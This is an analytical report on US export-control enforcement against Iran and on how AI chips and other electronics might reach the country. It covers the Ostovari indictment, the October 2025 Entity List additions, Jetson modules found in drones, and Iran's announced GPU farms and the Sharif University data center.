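On July 10, 2025, federal agents arrested Bahram Mohammad Ostovari as he arrived at Los Angeles International Airport. Ostovari, then 66, had homes in Tehran and Santa Monica and had been a US permanent resident since May 2020. He founded and runs a Tehran company that supplies signaling and communications systems to Iran's national railway and city metros.

The indictment has four counts: one of conspiracy and three of violating the embargo law, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that from May 2018 to July 2025 Ostovari bought electronics through two UAE companies he controlled, MH-SYS and Match Systech. Their employees allegedly told suppliers that the companies were the end users, then shipped the goods to Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iranian Engineering Company Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics*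 reports that he pleaded not guilty and a magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1.3 million bond.

The announcement refers to "sophisticated computer processors." The indictment lists 57 Intel Atom E3845 processors and 25 Intel Atom x7-E3950s, according to Kim, Burkhard and Albright in *Iranian Engineering Company CEO Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics*, an analysis from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. These are low-power chips for industrial machines, and the older model dates from 2013. They were inside touch-screen computers and computer modules for trains. Together, the 82 processors have at most a few percent of the computing power of one H100.

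The other goods were development kits for Texas Instruments microcontrollers (tiny processors that control equipment), radio-frequency amplifiers, driver panels for trains and 75 power supply modules. Everything on the list fits the railway business. Most countries could import the Atom processors and power modules without a US license, but Iran could not.

A Taiwanese manufacturer built the Atom-based computers and shipped them from Taiwan to the UAE. Prosecutors still included these computers in the case because the American processors inside were subject to US export controls. On the same principle, prosecutors could charge someone with diverting a Taiwanese-built GPU server if they could arrest a suspect and prove what the suspect knew.

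The power modules have the best-documented route. An employee of Match Systech ordered them from a Massachusetts manufacturer in March 2024. The manufacturer shipped them from Texas to the UAE and warned on its invoice that they were only for the named destination and end user. In late November, Match Systech allegedly shipped them from Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port and free-trade zone, to Bandar Abbas in Iran, labeled "electrical spare parts." An inspector who visited Match Systech that summer might well have found the modules still there, in line with the paperwork.

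In May 2020, an officer from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the other company, MH-SYS, who was using some microcontroller kits and amplifiers. According to the indictment, the goods had gone to Iran more than a year earlier. Ostovari allegedly told the employee to answer only by email and to say that the company had been inactive since 2019. He also suggested calling the goods "samples for evaluation." If the officer asked to see them, the employee was to say that MH-SYS had little storage space and kept no samples beyond six months.

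If the emails are genuine and the goods did go to Iran, the emails are strong evidence that Ostovari hid the destination on purpose. They also show the limits of checking on a buyer after delivery. BIS asked the right company the right question, but by then the goods were long gone, and prosecutors say the shipments to Iran continued for years.

Kim and colleagues blame weak checks by suppliers and by the UAE, and call for closer inspection of Iran-bound shipments that contain Western electronics. Such inspections would help if the customs declaration mentioned electronics, but a box declared as "electrical spare parts" might still get through. They also think it reasonable to assume that Ostovari wanted US residency to make violating the controls easier. That is speculative, since the alleged scheme began two years before he became a resident and depended on companies in the UAE. Residency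 also gave him reasons to travel to the US, the only country certain to arrest him.

An August 2025 court calendar still listed a five-day trial for Ostovari starting on September 2 (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025). On March 19, 2026, the court had him on its calendar for a "further status conference" and listed him as free on bond (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026). The charges were still pending at that point, so his intent and the destination of the goods were still only alleged.

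### Other prosecutions over technology for Iran

US prosecutions over illegal exports of computer equipment to Iran go back to at least 2006, when the American server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty. The company is now a major builder of servers for Nvidia's accelerators, but the case predates the use of GPUs for modern AI.

Two cases from 2026 involve other electronics. In June, federal agents arrested Jamshid Ghomi, a 63-year-old resident of Newport Coast, California. Prosecutors accuse him of selling networking, security and encryption equipment to Iran's nuclear and military establishment, according to *OC Man Charged with Illegally Supplying Iran with U.S. Computer Tech* (2026). Networking equipment is closer to AI infrastructure than train computers are, because data centers need it to connect their servers, but the case isn't evidence that Iran obtained accelerators. In July, ABC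 News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026) reported the conviction of a Massachusetts man for conspiring to export electronic components.

When it argued for a longer sentence for Kashani, the U.S. Department of Justice cited 11 export and sanctions cases, eight of them involving Iran. The Iran cases concerned carbon fiber, specialty metals, aircraft and helicopter parts, marine navigation equipment, electronic components and a money-transfer business. Only one of the 11 was described as involving computer products, and it concerned Libya. The list gives some idea of what earlier Iran cases were about, but prosecutors chose the cases for the sentences imposed, so they are not a representative sample. All 11 predate the advanced-chip controls of October 2022.

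### Why accelerator cases might be missing

None of the Iran prosecutions described above involves an AI accelerator. Such cases may still exist, since these are only a handful of prosecutions and some charges remain sealed for years. But even if there were no accelerator cases, or almost none, that would not by itself show that few accelerators reach Iran.

How much the absence of prosecutions proves depends on the chance that a shipment leads to a public case. If 20 shipments of accelerators reached Iran each year, and each had an independent one-in-50 chance of leading to charges, three years of shipments would produce an average of 1.2 cases, and the probability of no cases would be about 30 percent. With 200 shipments a year, the average would be 12 cases, and having none would be almost impossible. But if only one shipment in 1,000 led to charges, even 200 a year would leave a 55 percent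 chance of no cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a real detection rate. Without one, a lack of prosecutions is compatible with both a small trade and a large one.

Small flows are nevertheless a plausible part of the explanation. Iranian universities that publish equipment lists report very few accelerators, and a country that buys a few dozen cards a year gives investigators little to find. But once investigators have a suspect, a small shipment can be enough for a prosecution. Kashani's indictment included six power supplies and two software subscriptions.

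Suspects are harder to find when the goods are small and the buyer leaves few records. The evidence against both Kashani and Ostovari is mostly emails, along with end-user declarations and invoices. Both men used companies with long-term suppliers, bank accounts and staff who put things in writing. Someone who buys four GPUs for cash in a Dubai shop and carries them to Tehran in a suitcase leaves almost none of this evidence. This reasoning applies less to eight-GPU servers, which are heavy, expensive and usually sold to companies with an account. If Iran imports many of those, some of the purchases should have left records.

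The reach of US law probably matters more. Kashani was an American citizen and Ostovari a permanent resident, and agents arrested both in the United States. The complaint against Kashani also describes the Coworker and the managing director in Iran, and the defense noted that many participants may never have faced charges. The United States used sanctions against Najafi, Khademi and Mirdamadi. If an Iranian company buys accelerators from a dealer in Shenzhen, prosecutors might have no one they can arrest, even if they know about the sale.

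The same pattern appears in GPU smuggling cases involving China, which are far more numerous. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one case against a New York marketing executive and his partners and another involving a company in Tampa. Investigators can find accelerator smuggling when Americans take part. If Iranian buyers use only foreign dealers, they would not show up in these prosecutions.

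US sanctions and export blacklists offer a partial check on this explanation, because the government can list a foreign seller without arresting anyone. In October 2025, it listed companies in China that had sold electronics to Iran. If officials knew of dealers who regularly supplied Iran with accelerators, they could list them too. A continued lack of such listings would suggest that officials either don't know of any such dealers or have other reasons for not listing them.

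Investigators' priorities may also play a part. The lawyer David Rybicki told Gerut that the top priority in export enforcement "is anything with a China nexus." In Iran cases, drone and missile parts are an obvious priority because investigators can recover them from wreckage, which they can't do with an accelerator in a Tehran server room. Weapons are not agents' only concern, though, since they spent years on each of the two main cases, which involve a payment network and a railway.

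Those years suggest another explanation, which is that accelerator cases may not have become public yet. Ostovari's alleged scheme began in 2018, BIS asked about it in 2020, and the arrest came in 2025. Kashani's case was faster, and charges came about seven months after the last purchases and nearly three years after the conspiracy began. Rybicki expects most current investigations to take several years to produce charges. Nvidia's H100 only went on sale in 2022, and Iranian demand for large numbers of accelerators is probably more recent than that. Cases over shipments in 2024 and 2025 could easily become public in 2028 or later.

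Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few accelerators reach Iran | Equipment lists, tenders and photographs from many Iranian data centers that show only scattered cards |
| Shipments are too small to detect | Many accelerators in Iran, with serial numbers that lead back to retail shops and single-card sales |
| Sellers are beyond US reach | Serial numbers that lead back to foreign dealers with no US staff or customers |
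| Investigators focus on China and weapons | Internal records of tips about GPUs for Iran that agencies did not pursue |
| Cases take years to appear | New indictments over shipments made several years earlier |

Serial numbers would be the most useful of these. A manufacturer can usually match a serial number to the first buyer, and sometimes to the next distributor. A few dozen numbers from one Iranian data center could show whether the chips came from an American reseller, a shop in Dubai or a server dealer in China. Iranian owners have good reason to hide them, but they sometimes appear in photographs, resale listings or a technician's request for help.

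For now, the cases best support two of the explanations, the limits of US jurisdiction and the long delay before charges. The lack of prosecutions is evidence against a large trade run by people in the United States, but it is weak evidence about purchases from dealers in the Gulf or China, where an Iranian buyer of accelerators would be more likely to shop.

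## Electronics bought through China and Hong Kong: the October 2025 US listings

The US government arrested Kashani and Ostovari, but it cannot easily arrest sellers who stay in China, so it mostly blacklists them. On October 8, 2025, it listed 26 companies and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that it linked to Iran or to armed groups Iran supports. The goods it described were electronic parts for drones, aircraft parts and chemical equipment. It did not accuse any of the companies of supplying AI accelerators.

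### A Commerce Department action

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), shows that the Commerce Department made the listings. Press reports disagreed about which department had acted. Iran International's *US sanctions alleged network tied to Iran energy exports, US-made chips* credited the Treasury in one passage and the Commerce Department in another, probably because the Treasury announced separate sanctions the next day against a network that ships Iranian petroleum gas.

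An Entity List entry requires a company's suppliers to seek a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but unlike a Treasury designation, it does not freeze the company's assets.

A committee of officials from several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US interests or might do so, and it doesn't have to publish its evidence. The October listings contain one paragraph of allegations for each group of companies.

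| Listed parties | Location | US allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, two of them under the Arrow name | Mainland China and Hong Kong | Helped buy US electronics later found in drones of Iranian-backed groups, including the Houthis in Yemen |
| Five companies | Mainland China and Hong Kong | Helped buy US electronics found in drones that Israel recovered around October 7, 2023, including from Hamas |
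| Goodview Global | Mainland China | Belonged to a network supplying drone and other parts to front companies of the Qods Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| Three addresses | Hong Kong | Served a network that bought for Shiraz Electronics Industries, an Iranian military manufacturer |
| Seven companies | Turkey | Diverted US goods to Iran, including to blacklisted parties |
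| TGB Aviation | Turkey | Had links to shipments of US aircraft parts to Iran |
| Sisdoz and Royal Impact Trading | Turkey and the UAE | Diverted US goods to Iran, including chemical equipment |

BIS based its case against the first 15 Chinese companies on wreckage that Gulf states had collected since 2017 and Israel since 2023. Investigators found US-made electronics in the wreckage and linked some of the purchases to the companies. BIS did not name any electronic component, manufacturer or part number, so the parts could have been anything from voltage regulators to processors.

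The wreckage is also weaker evidence about Iran's own purchases than the headlines suggested. BIS described the drones as "operated by Iranian proxies" and did not say whether the parts had passed through Iran. Some parts may have gone to Iranian factories that built drones for the Houthis, and others may have gone directly to buyers in Yemen. The allegations about Goodview, the Hong Kong addresses and the Turkish and Emirati companies concern Iran's purchases more directly.

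### Arrow's removal from the list

Arrow Electronics, a Colorado company with sales of $28 billion in 2024, distributes other companies' chips and components to manufacturers. BIS listed Arrow China Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), along with six other names that BIS believed the Hong Kong company used. Arrow spokesman John Hourigan said that the subsidiaries had fully complied with US export rules and that Arrow was discussing the matter with BIS.

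The restrictions lasted nine days. The Commerce Department lifted them by letter on October 17, and Arrow announced the decision the next day, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The formal removal took effect on November 10, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

The notice removed Arrow China and the six aliases, but Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd. stayed on the list at the same addresses. Hourigan had called that company a subsidiary when BIS listed it. He now said that it was not affiliated with Arrow, but that the companies behind the six aliases were. If his second statement was right, BIS had listed real Arrow businesses as aliases of an unrelated company, and Arrow had at first mistaken that company for a subsidiary.

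BIS said it based the removals on new information about how the aliases were related to Arrow China and on the companies' promises to strengthen their export compliance. It concluded that the companies did not pose a significant risk, but it did not withdraw its statement that some of the drone parts had come through them. BIS had accused them only of having "facilitated" purchases, which does not require them to have known the destination, so Arrow may have followed every rule and still sold parts that ended up in a Houthi drone.

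The listing threatened Arrow far more than it did most of the others, because a distributor of American chips can't function if American manufacturers need a license for every shipment. But a small trading company in Beijing can keep buying the same chips from a Chinese wholesaler. The wholesaler breaks US law by selling to it but has little reason to fear arrest.

### How a part reaches Iran through resales

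Chipmakers sell through distributors because they don't want to deal with thousands of small customers. The distributors' customers often resell parts as well, particularly when they have ordered too many.

Suppose an American company sells 50,000 microcontrollers to a distributor in Shanghai. The distributor sells 2,000 of them to a factory that makes crop-spraying drones. The factory discontinues a product and sells 800 leftover chips to a broker in Shenzhen, who advertises them online. A Hong Kong trading company buys 300 and sends them to a front company for an Iranian drone manufacturer. The distributor has broken no US rule if it had no reason to suspect the factory. The factory and the broker may never have heard of the Iranian buyer.

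Investigators who find one of these chips in wreckage have to trace its sales forward from the manufacturer. The markings on a small chip usually identify only its production lot. The manufacturer can look up which distributors received that lot, and a cooperative distributor can list its customers. After that, investigators depend on the records of Chinese companies that have no duty to help them. The trace is therefore most reliable at the start of the chain, where the sellers are least likely to have known the chips would go to Iran. This may be how a company as large as Arrow came to be listed.

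The Treasury had identified Iranian buyers in an earlier case. In February 2025 it sanctioned six companies in Hong Kong and mainland China for acquiring drone parts for an Iranian company, Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra, and its subsidiary, according to Iran International's *US adds Iranian firms to tech export blacklist over drone, missile links* (2025). The Treasury said these buyers supplied Iran's drone and missile programs. Neither this case nor the October listings trace a particular part through every sale.

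The chip market is so large that Iran could buy parts for thousands of drones without visibly affecting global sales or Chinese import totals. Gerut notes that the industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year and that AI processors are a small percentage of them. China imported $349.4 billion of semiconductors in 2023.

Accelerators are harder to hide in this way. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a seller can afford to investigate each customer, and a buyer can't plausibly claim it is surplus from a crop-spraying project. But a buyer can still name a false end user. In a case involving China that Gerut describes, prosecutors say a New York marketing executive and two partners tried to buy Nvidia servers by claiming the customers were companies in Thailand. One supplier's compliance checks stopped the first order, for 750 servers, and a second order for 500 also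 failed.

### Why BIS lists addresses

A blacklisted trader can register a new company and keep trading from the same office. Exporters usually screen customers by comparing their names with the blacklist, so the new company passes. If BIS lists the office's address, the exporter's software can still flag an order if the shipping documents show it.

All three addresses listed in October are in Hong Kong. Two are Rooms 1605 and 1605A of the Ho King Commercial Center, an office building in Mong Kok, and the third is on a main street in Yuen Long, near the mainland border. The Bureau of Industry and Security linked all three to the network of Emily Liu, whom the Treasury had sanctioned for supporting Shiraz Electronics Industries.

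Any company at these addresses now needs a license for items on the Commerce Control List and for the cheap drone-related parts that BIS added to its Iran controls in 2023. For the named companies, the license requirement covers everything under US export jurisdiction. The narrower scope for addresses makes sense because innocent companies may share them. Many Hong Kong companies register at the office of a service firm that handles their mail and paperwork, and hundreds can have the same address.

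After the October action, BIS had 19 entries that listed only an address, 18 of them in China and one in Turkey, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Listing addresses makes it harder for a network to start again, since it has to find new premises as well as a new name. But a network can still rent a room on another floor or give exporters a freight company's address.

### Nvidia Jetson modules in drones

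The parts in the October case were unidentified, but Ukrainian investigators have published records of an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Shahed drone. The drone's origin matters because Russia builds its own Shahed-136s, which it calls Geran-2s, and a Jetson installed in a Russian factory is not evidence of what Iran can buy.

War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, lists a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit as a component of a drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in the Sumy region in June 2025. This small computer compared images from the drone's camera with stored models so that the drone could correct its aim or choose a target by itself, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136*.

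The intelligence service concluded that Iran had made the drone, based on its body material, workmanship and electronics layout. It said some of the changes might be joint work with Russia. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 foreign components identified in Russian drones and missiles* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the service was calling the series "likely of Iranian origin," which is slightly weaker wording.

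Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, described what appears to be the same type of drone in *Drone hunters in Ukraine find new sophisticated technology*, an Associated Press report published by The Independent. The drone was white, while most Russian attack drones are black, and its labels followed an Iranian system. Other experts said the labels were not conclusive but thought Iran might well have sold the drone to Russia for testing in combat. Beskrestnov counted eight antennas, but the intelligence service found four on its sample, so they may have described different aircraft.

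The navigation equipment gives some further support for an Iranian origin. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that early Iranian-made drones carried an Iranian satellite receiver called Nasir. The Russian factory in Izhevsk replaced it with a Russian model, while the other, at Alabuga, used Nasirs until its supply ran out and then bought Chinese units. An old Nasir could therefore have come from an Alabuga drone, but the one in the MS001 was upgraded.

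Iran probably built the MS001's airframe, but it is less certain who fitted the Jetson. If Iranian engineers did, at least one module reached Iran. If Russian engineers added it after delivery, the module may never have been in Iran.

Other finds add little evidence about Iranian supply:

| Weapon | Probable country of manufacture | Reported AI module |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 MS001 drone | Iran, perhaps with Russian changes | Jetson Orin Nano |
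| V2U drone | Russia | Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer |
| Monokhrom missile | Russia | Jetson |
| Shahed-107 drone | Iran | None reported |

The V2U's Jetson is in a Chinese-built Leetop A203 minicomputer, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. More recently, in August, ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reported a Jetson in the missile. Both cases show that Russia has a supply of Jetsons, which makes it more plausible that Russian engineers fitted the one in the MS001. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals components of Russia's new Shahed UAV* (2025) lists electronics from the United States, Switzerland, China, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Ireland in the Shahed-107, but mentions no AI computer.

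Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that no public examination of a downed Iranian drone had identified AI components between February 28 and June 1. Iranian media have advertised AI in the Shahed-161 and Arash-2 drones, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed the claim. Unconfirmed photographs from near Dubai's Jebel Ali port showed wreckage with a serial marking from the factory in Izhevsk. If they are genuine, Iran was using at least one drone made in Russia, so a Jetson found in a drone that Iran launched might have come from a Russian supplier.

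Even if Iran has a steady supply of Jetsons, that is weak evidence that it can get data-center chips. The Orin module costs $249 and Nvidia intends it for developers and students, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. A buyer can order a few online and carry them in a coat pocket. The Orin Nano performs about 10 to 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second, depending on the version, so matching one H100 would take roughly 60 to 100 of them. A thousand drones with one module each would carry about as much computing power as one or two eight-GPU servers, and nobody could use it to train a large model.

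The drone's software doesn't require a data center either. An engineer can use one or two gaming cards to train a small program to recognize vehicles or power stations, then copy it to every drone.

### Chinese technology already in Iran

China has large stocks of Nvidia chips and its own accelerator manufacturers, which makes it the most obvious place for Iran to look for accelerators, but researchers have documented only other kinds of Chinese technology in Iran. Recorded Future describes equipment from Huawei and ZTE for inspecting internet traffic, and surveillance cameras from Hikvision and Tiandy, much of it bought through front companies. This equipment shows that Chinese companies' products reach the Iranian state despite US sanctions. Neither the equipment nor an Iranian official's May 2026 statement about imported Chinese hardware for controlling the internet shows that Iran has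 received AI accelerators.

In a more serious allegation, two senior US officials told Reuters in March 2026 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military for about a year (Holland and Alper, 2026, *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*). One said the help had "almost certainly" included training. The officials spoke anonymously during a war with Iran, and they did not say what the tools were or whether they came from the United States. SMIC did not immediately respond.

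If the allegation is true, Iran might be able to make some of the simpler chips it now buys through Hong Kong. It could not make anything like an H100, which requires a complete production line of extremely precise machines, a supply of specialized memory, and years of experience that even SMIC has struggled to gain under US export controls.

### Nvidia chips resold from China

Iranian buyers could also get Nvidia accelerators from dealers in China, where smugglers have brought many. Florida prosecutors say one scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, Gerut reports. Twenty of those chips would be more than the universities in Isfahan and Qom have disclosed in total. The dealers already know how to obtain chips without the manufacturer's approval, and a sale to Iran may not break Chinese law.

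None of the smuggling cases that Gerut describes has a named Iranian buyer. Dealers also have commercial reasons to keep the chips in China. Scarcity has pushed up the price, and a dealer in Shenzhen can sell to a Chinese AI company that pays in yuan, collects the goods locally and may order hundreds more. An Iranian customer has to offer enough to make up for the trouble of shipping and the risk that banks may block the payment. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which makes a large purchase riskier for a buyer who can't send a broken server back.

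Older chips are the most likely to be resold. As Chinese data centers install newer accelerators, they will have A100s and V100s to sell, and foreign buyers will face less competition for them. Single plug-in cards would also suit the small traders who already supply Iran with electronics. But the companies in the October listings dealt in components, and there is no public evidence that any of them sold accelerators.

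### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators would end Iran's dependence on smuggled American hardware. If Huawei and the Chinese government agreed, Iran could order the chips from the manufacturer and get technical support. But even governments that are friendly to China and not under sanctions have had trouble buying them.

In August 2026, Huawei was bidding to supply Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. A sale would have been the first confirmed Ascend export, after more than a year of attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Malaysia had announced a national AI system using Huawei chips in 2025, then distanced itself from the project when the White House raised concerns. An unannounced sale to Iran is possible, but as of that August it would have had no confirmed precedent.

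Production is one obstacle, because accelerators need stacks of fast memory that Huawei has trouble getting under US controls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of this memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Chinese customers want most of what Huawei can make. A small order would still be feasible, since the whole Egyptian bid has the computing power of only a few hundred top Nvidia chips, and a tenth of it would be a significant purchase for an Iranian university.

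US pressure is another obstacle. In May 2025 the United States warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate its export controls, because they may have been designed and produced with US technology (Lim, 2025). The warning would do little to deter an Iranian ministry already under sanctions, but Huawei has more to lose. US prosecutors charged it in 2019 with deceiving banks about its business in Iran, and an open sale there could also hurt its prospects with the Gulf states that Iran attacked in 2026.

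Ascend chips would also be harder for an Iranian buyer to use, because most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Ascend uses a different one. Engineers used to gaming cards and a few A100s would have to adapt their programs and fix new bugs. A used Nvidia card from a Chinese dealer is therefore the easier purchase for a small Iranian company or laboratory, while Ascend makes more sense for a large state project with Beijing's support.

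## The Iranian government's GPU purchases and the Sharif University data center

In the spring of 2025, Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice president for science and technology, told a parliamentary commission that his office had allocated a significant part of its resources to GPUs. He did not say which GPUs, how many he had ordered, what they cost or who supplied them. That year his office also promised three "GPU farms" and unveiled a national AI platform it had developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. On April 6, 2026, an airstrike hit Sharif's data center. The data center probably contained GPUs, but neither the government nor the university has said how many.

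### The three GPU farms

Afshin's office, the Vice Presidency for Science, Technology and Knowledge-Based Economy, oversees the government's AI strategy, according to Recorded Future. The office budgets by the Iranian calendar, in which the year 1403 ended on March 20, 2025.

| Date of statement | Promise or claim | What officials showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Three GPU farms by June, the first in May | Nothing | Late: in August the office was still promising a farm |
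| March 2025 | Prototype of a national AI platform, with the final version due in March 2026 | A ceremony, a screenshot and a web page | Critics could not use it in April 2025; final version unclear |
| Spring 2025 | Large GPU purchases in 1403; 12 universities and nearly 20 companies connected to the platform | No chip models, numbers, prices or suppliers | Some purchases likely; amount unknown |
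| August 2025 | All GPUs running by about October | Nothing beyond a statement that the equipment was ready | Unclear |

Data Center Dynamics reported that Afshin had promised to open Iran's first GPU-based data center by 2025, but noted that it was unclear which GPUs the center would use. Afshin also said Iran was developing its own chip production through the "Sahand National Project," about which the publication found little information.

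By February 2025 the office was promising three GPU farms, in Tehran, on Kish Island and in other provinces. Mojtaba Alizadeh, an assistant to Afshin, said the first would open in May at a university he did not name. All three would be running by June, according to *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025), a report from the Iranian news agency ANA. The Kish farm would be among the best equipped and would serve the oil industry. Oil companies use GPUs to turn seismic recordings into images of underground rock, so that farm might have done little AI work.

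A "GPU farm" could be anything from a room with 20 gaming cards to a hall with a thousand accelerators. Alizadeh said the goal was to show the world that Iran was making progress in AI, which even a small farm might do if it were well publicized.

In August, Afshin said the equipment was ready and his office was trying to start all the GPUs in early October, according to ANA's *VP* (2025). Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* appears to report the same promise with an earlier date. Both dates may come from a reference to the start of the Iranian month of Mehr on September 23. Afshin warned of a possible slight delay "due to the country's circumstances." Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June, but the first farm was due in May, so the bombing can explain only part of the delay.

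Both August reports describe a single farm that had not yet opened, which is hard to reconcile with three farms by June, although the phrase "all GPUs" does not rule out that some were already running. It is unclear whether the farm opened in the autumn.

### Afshin's statement about the purchases

The claim about GPU spending comes from *VP*, an undated news item from CISTC, the Vice Presidency's center for international cooperation. Afshin discussed priorities for the new Iranian year and mentioned a quantum technology program due by June 21, 2025, so he probably spoke between late March and mid-June.

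The office probably did buy GPUs. Afshin was telling legislators how he had used public money, and they could have asked to see the results. Money can be allocated without the goods arriving, but he said in August that the equipment was ready, which suggests that at least some had arrived.

The size of the purchase is much less certain. Afshin described it as "a significant portion" of an unstated sum. Officials gain prestige by making the purchase sound large and protect their suppliers by withholding details, and this wording let him do both. The office's budget allows only a rough estimate of how many GPUs it could have bought.

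Afshin also did not say whether he meant gaming cards or data-center accelerators. The difference matters for sanctions enforcement as well as for computing power. Thousands of shops sell gaming cards, but far fewer dealers handle eight-GPU servers, so a model name would help investigators narrow down the sellers.

The office's statements don't describe a supply route. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) cites a European Union report which found that Iran's hardware imports for AI came mainly from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and also from China, Turkey and India. This is consistent with the cases involving other electronics, but it doesn't show where Afshin's GPUs came from or whether the imports included accelerators. Persian-language tender notices, customs records or audit reports may contain more information than his public remarks.

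Other state institutions have been more open. IranDoc, the state institute that archives Iranian theses, built its own AI server between October 2024 and August 2025. The server apparently used six Nvidia RTX cards, which are gaming or workstation cards, not accelerators, according to Jalalimanesh's project summary, *توسعه زیرساخت سخت‌افزاری هوش مصنوعی مقرون‌به‌صرفه و توسعه‌پذیر*. IranDoc wanted to run open models such as a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek. That model takes up about 140 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, and six cards with 24 gigabytes each would have 144. If the cards were RTX 4090s, the server would have about as much computing power as one H100.

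Isfahan University of Technology also discloses the model and number of its accelerators. These examples show that Iranian state bodies can publish such details. But the Vice Presidency has a stronger reason to keep them secret if it bought more or newer hardware and wants to use the same suppliers again.

### The national AI platform

A team of Sharif professors began building the platform in the autumn of 2024, according to Farhikhtegan (2025), a Tehran daily. In January 2025 they showed a demonstration version at an exhibition attended by Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, where Afshin promised a first version by March and a "fast processing center" by late May.

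Officials unveiled the prototype on March 15. Its creators said it had a "GPU-based processing infrastructure," language models, and applications for various industries, Iran International reported. They planned to test it, then give experts and companies limited access, then open it to the public. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a Sharif research institute, said the platform ran on the national network, so it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

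The website went offline within hours. Seyed Mohammad Mohammadzadeh Ziabari, vice chair of the computer trade guild's AI commission, eventually got a link from a Sharif professor, but nothing on the page worked. The Sharif team then changed the page and said it was only for information. Arash Abbasi, a former deputy head of Iran's National AI Organization, told Farhikhtegan that officials had shown only a screenshot at the ceremony. Abbasi thought a national platform should give students and startups affordable access to computing power, and he saw no sign that this one did.

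Both critics thought the government should have given private companies a larger role, so they had reason to be harsh. But Sharif's explanation of the web page supports their main complaint, that outsiders had nothing to test. Afshin had said 38 companies took part in the project, but the newspaper could find no information about them.

The technical details suggest that the prototype needed little hardware. The team used open-source models and examined 390 million tokens, or word fragments, to develop the platform. If it used all of them to train an existing model with seven billion parameters, at about six operations per parameter for each token, the training would take roughly 16 billion billion operations. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in about 11 hours. The team may have done more training than it described, but the announced work did not require a GPU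 farm.

Rabiei also said the team could add a model such as DeepSeek. The hardware needed would depend on the version. The smallest DeepSeek models run on one gaming card, while the full 671-billion-parameter model needs about 670 gigabytes just to store its parameters at 8 bits each, slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100s.

Afshin's report that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were "already connected" is equally hard to convert into a chip count. Each may have had its own share of a large cluster, or a few people at each may have had a password. One eight-GPU server could handle ordinary chatbot use by all of them if only a few dozen people used it at a time. His claim and the critics' complaints in April could both be true if the organizations had private access or connected after the complaints.

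In August 2025 the Vice Presidency unveiled another part of the program, AI assistants for government ministers. The energy ministry's assistant, designed at K. N. Toosi University of Technology, answers questions in Persian and English from 800 laws and 10,000 related documents, according to Farhikhtegan's *دانشگاه تهران پیروز وزن‌کشی دستیاران* (2025). So the program produced some software, but a single small server could search a collection of that size.

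The platform's closest link to a physical site is Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project and also directed the university's High Performance Computing Center. The center served AI researchers and offered its users about six terabytes of images, video, sound and text for machine learning, but the page describing these datasets does not list any hardware.

Sharif is also a plausible site for the first GPU farm. Alizadeh had said the farm would open at a university in May, close to Afshin's deadline for the fast processing center. Asadi already directed a center with that name, so the new one may have been an expansion.

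The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan had sanctioned Sharif over its role in military and missile projects. The university therefore had good reason to leave its name off an order for foreign GPUs, and the Vice Presidency or a trading company may have bought them on its behalf.

### The strike of April 6, 2026

The strike came in the early hours, five weeks into the war. In an open letter to universities abroad (Sharif University of Technology, 2026), Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishy, wrote that a direct US-Israeli airstrike on the Information and Communication Technology Center had destroyed servers, other digital infrastructure and research data collected over decades. He did not mention AI or GPUs in the letter.

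At the site the next day, Tajrishy said the attackers had destroyed "the entire infrastructure" because they did not want Iran to achieve AI technology, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. He added that the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian and provided services to hundreds of companies. Iranian authorities described one of the damaged buildings as an AI center that housed critical databases.

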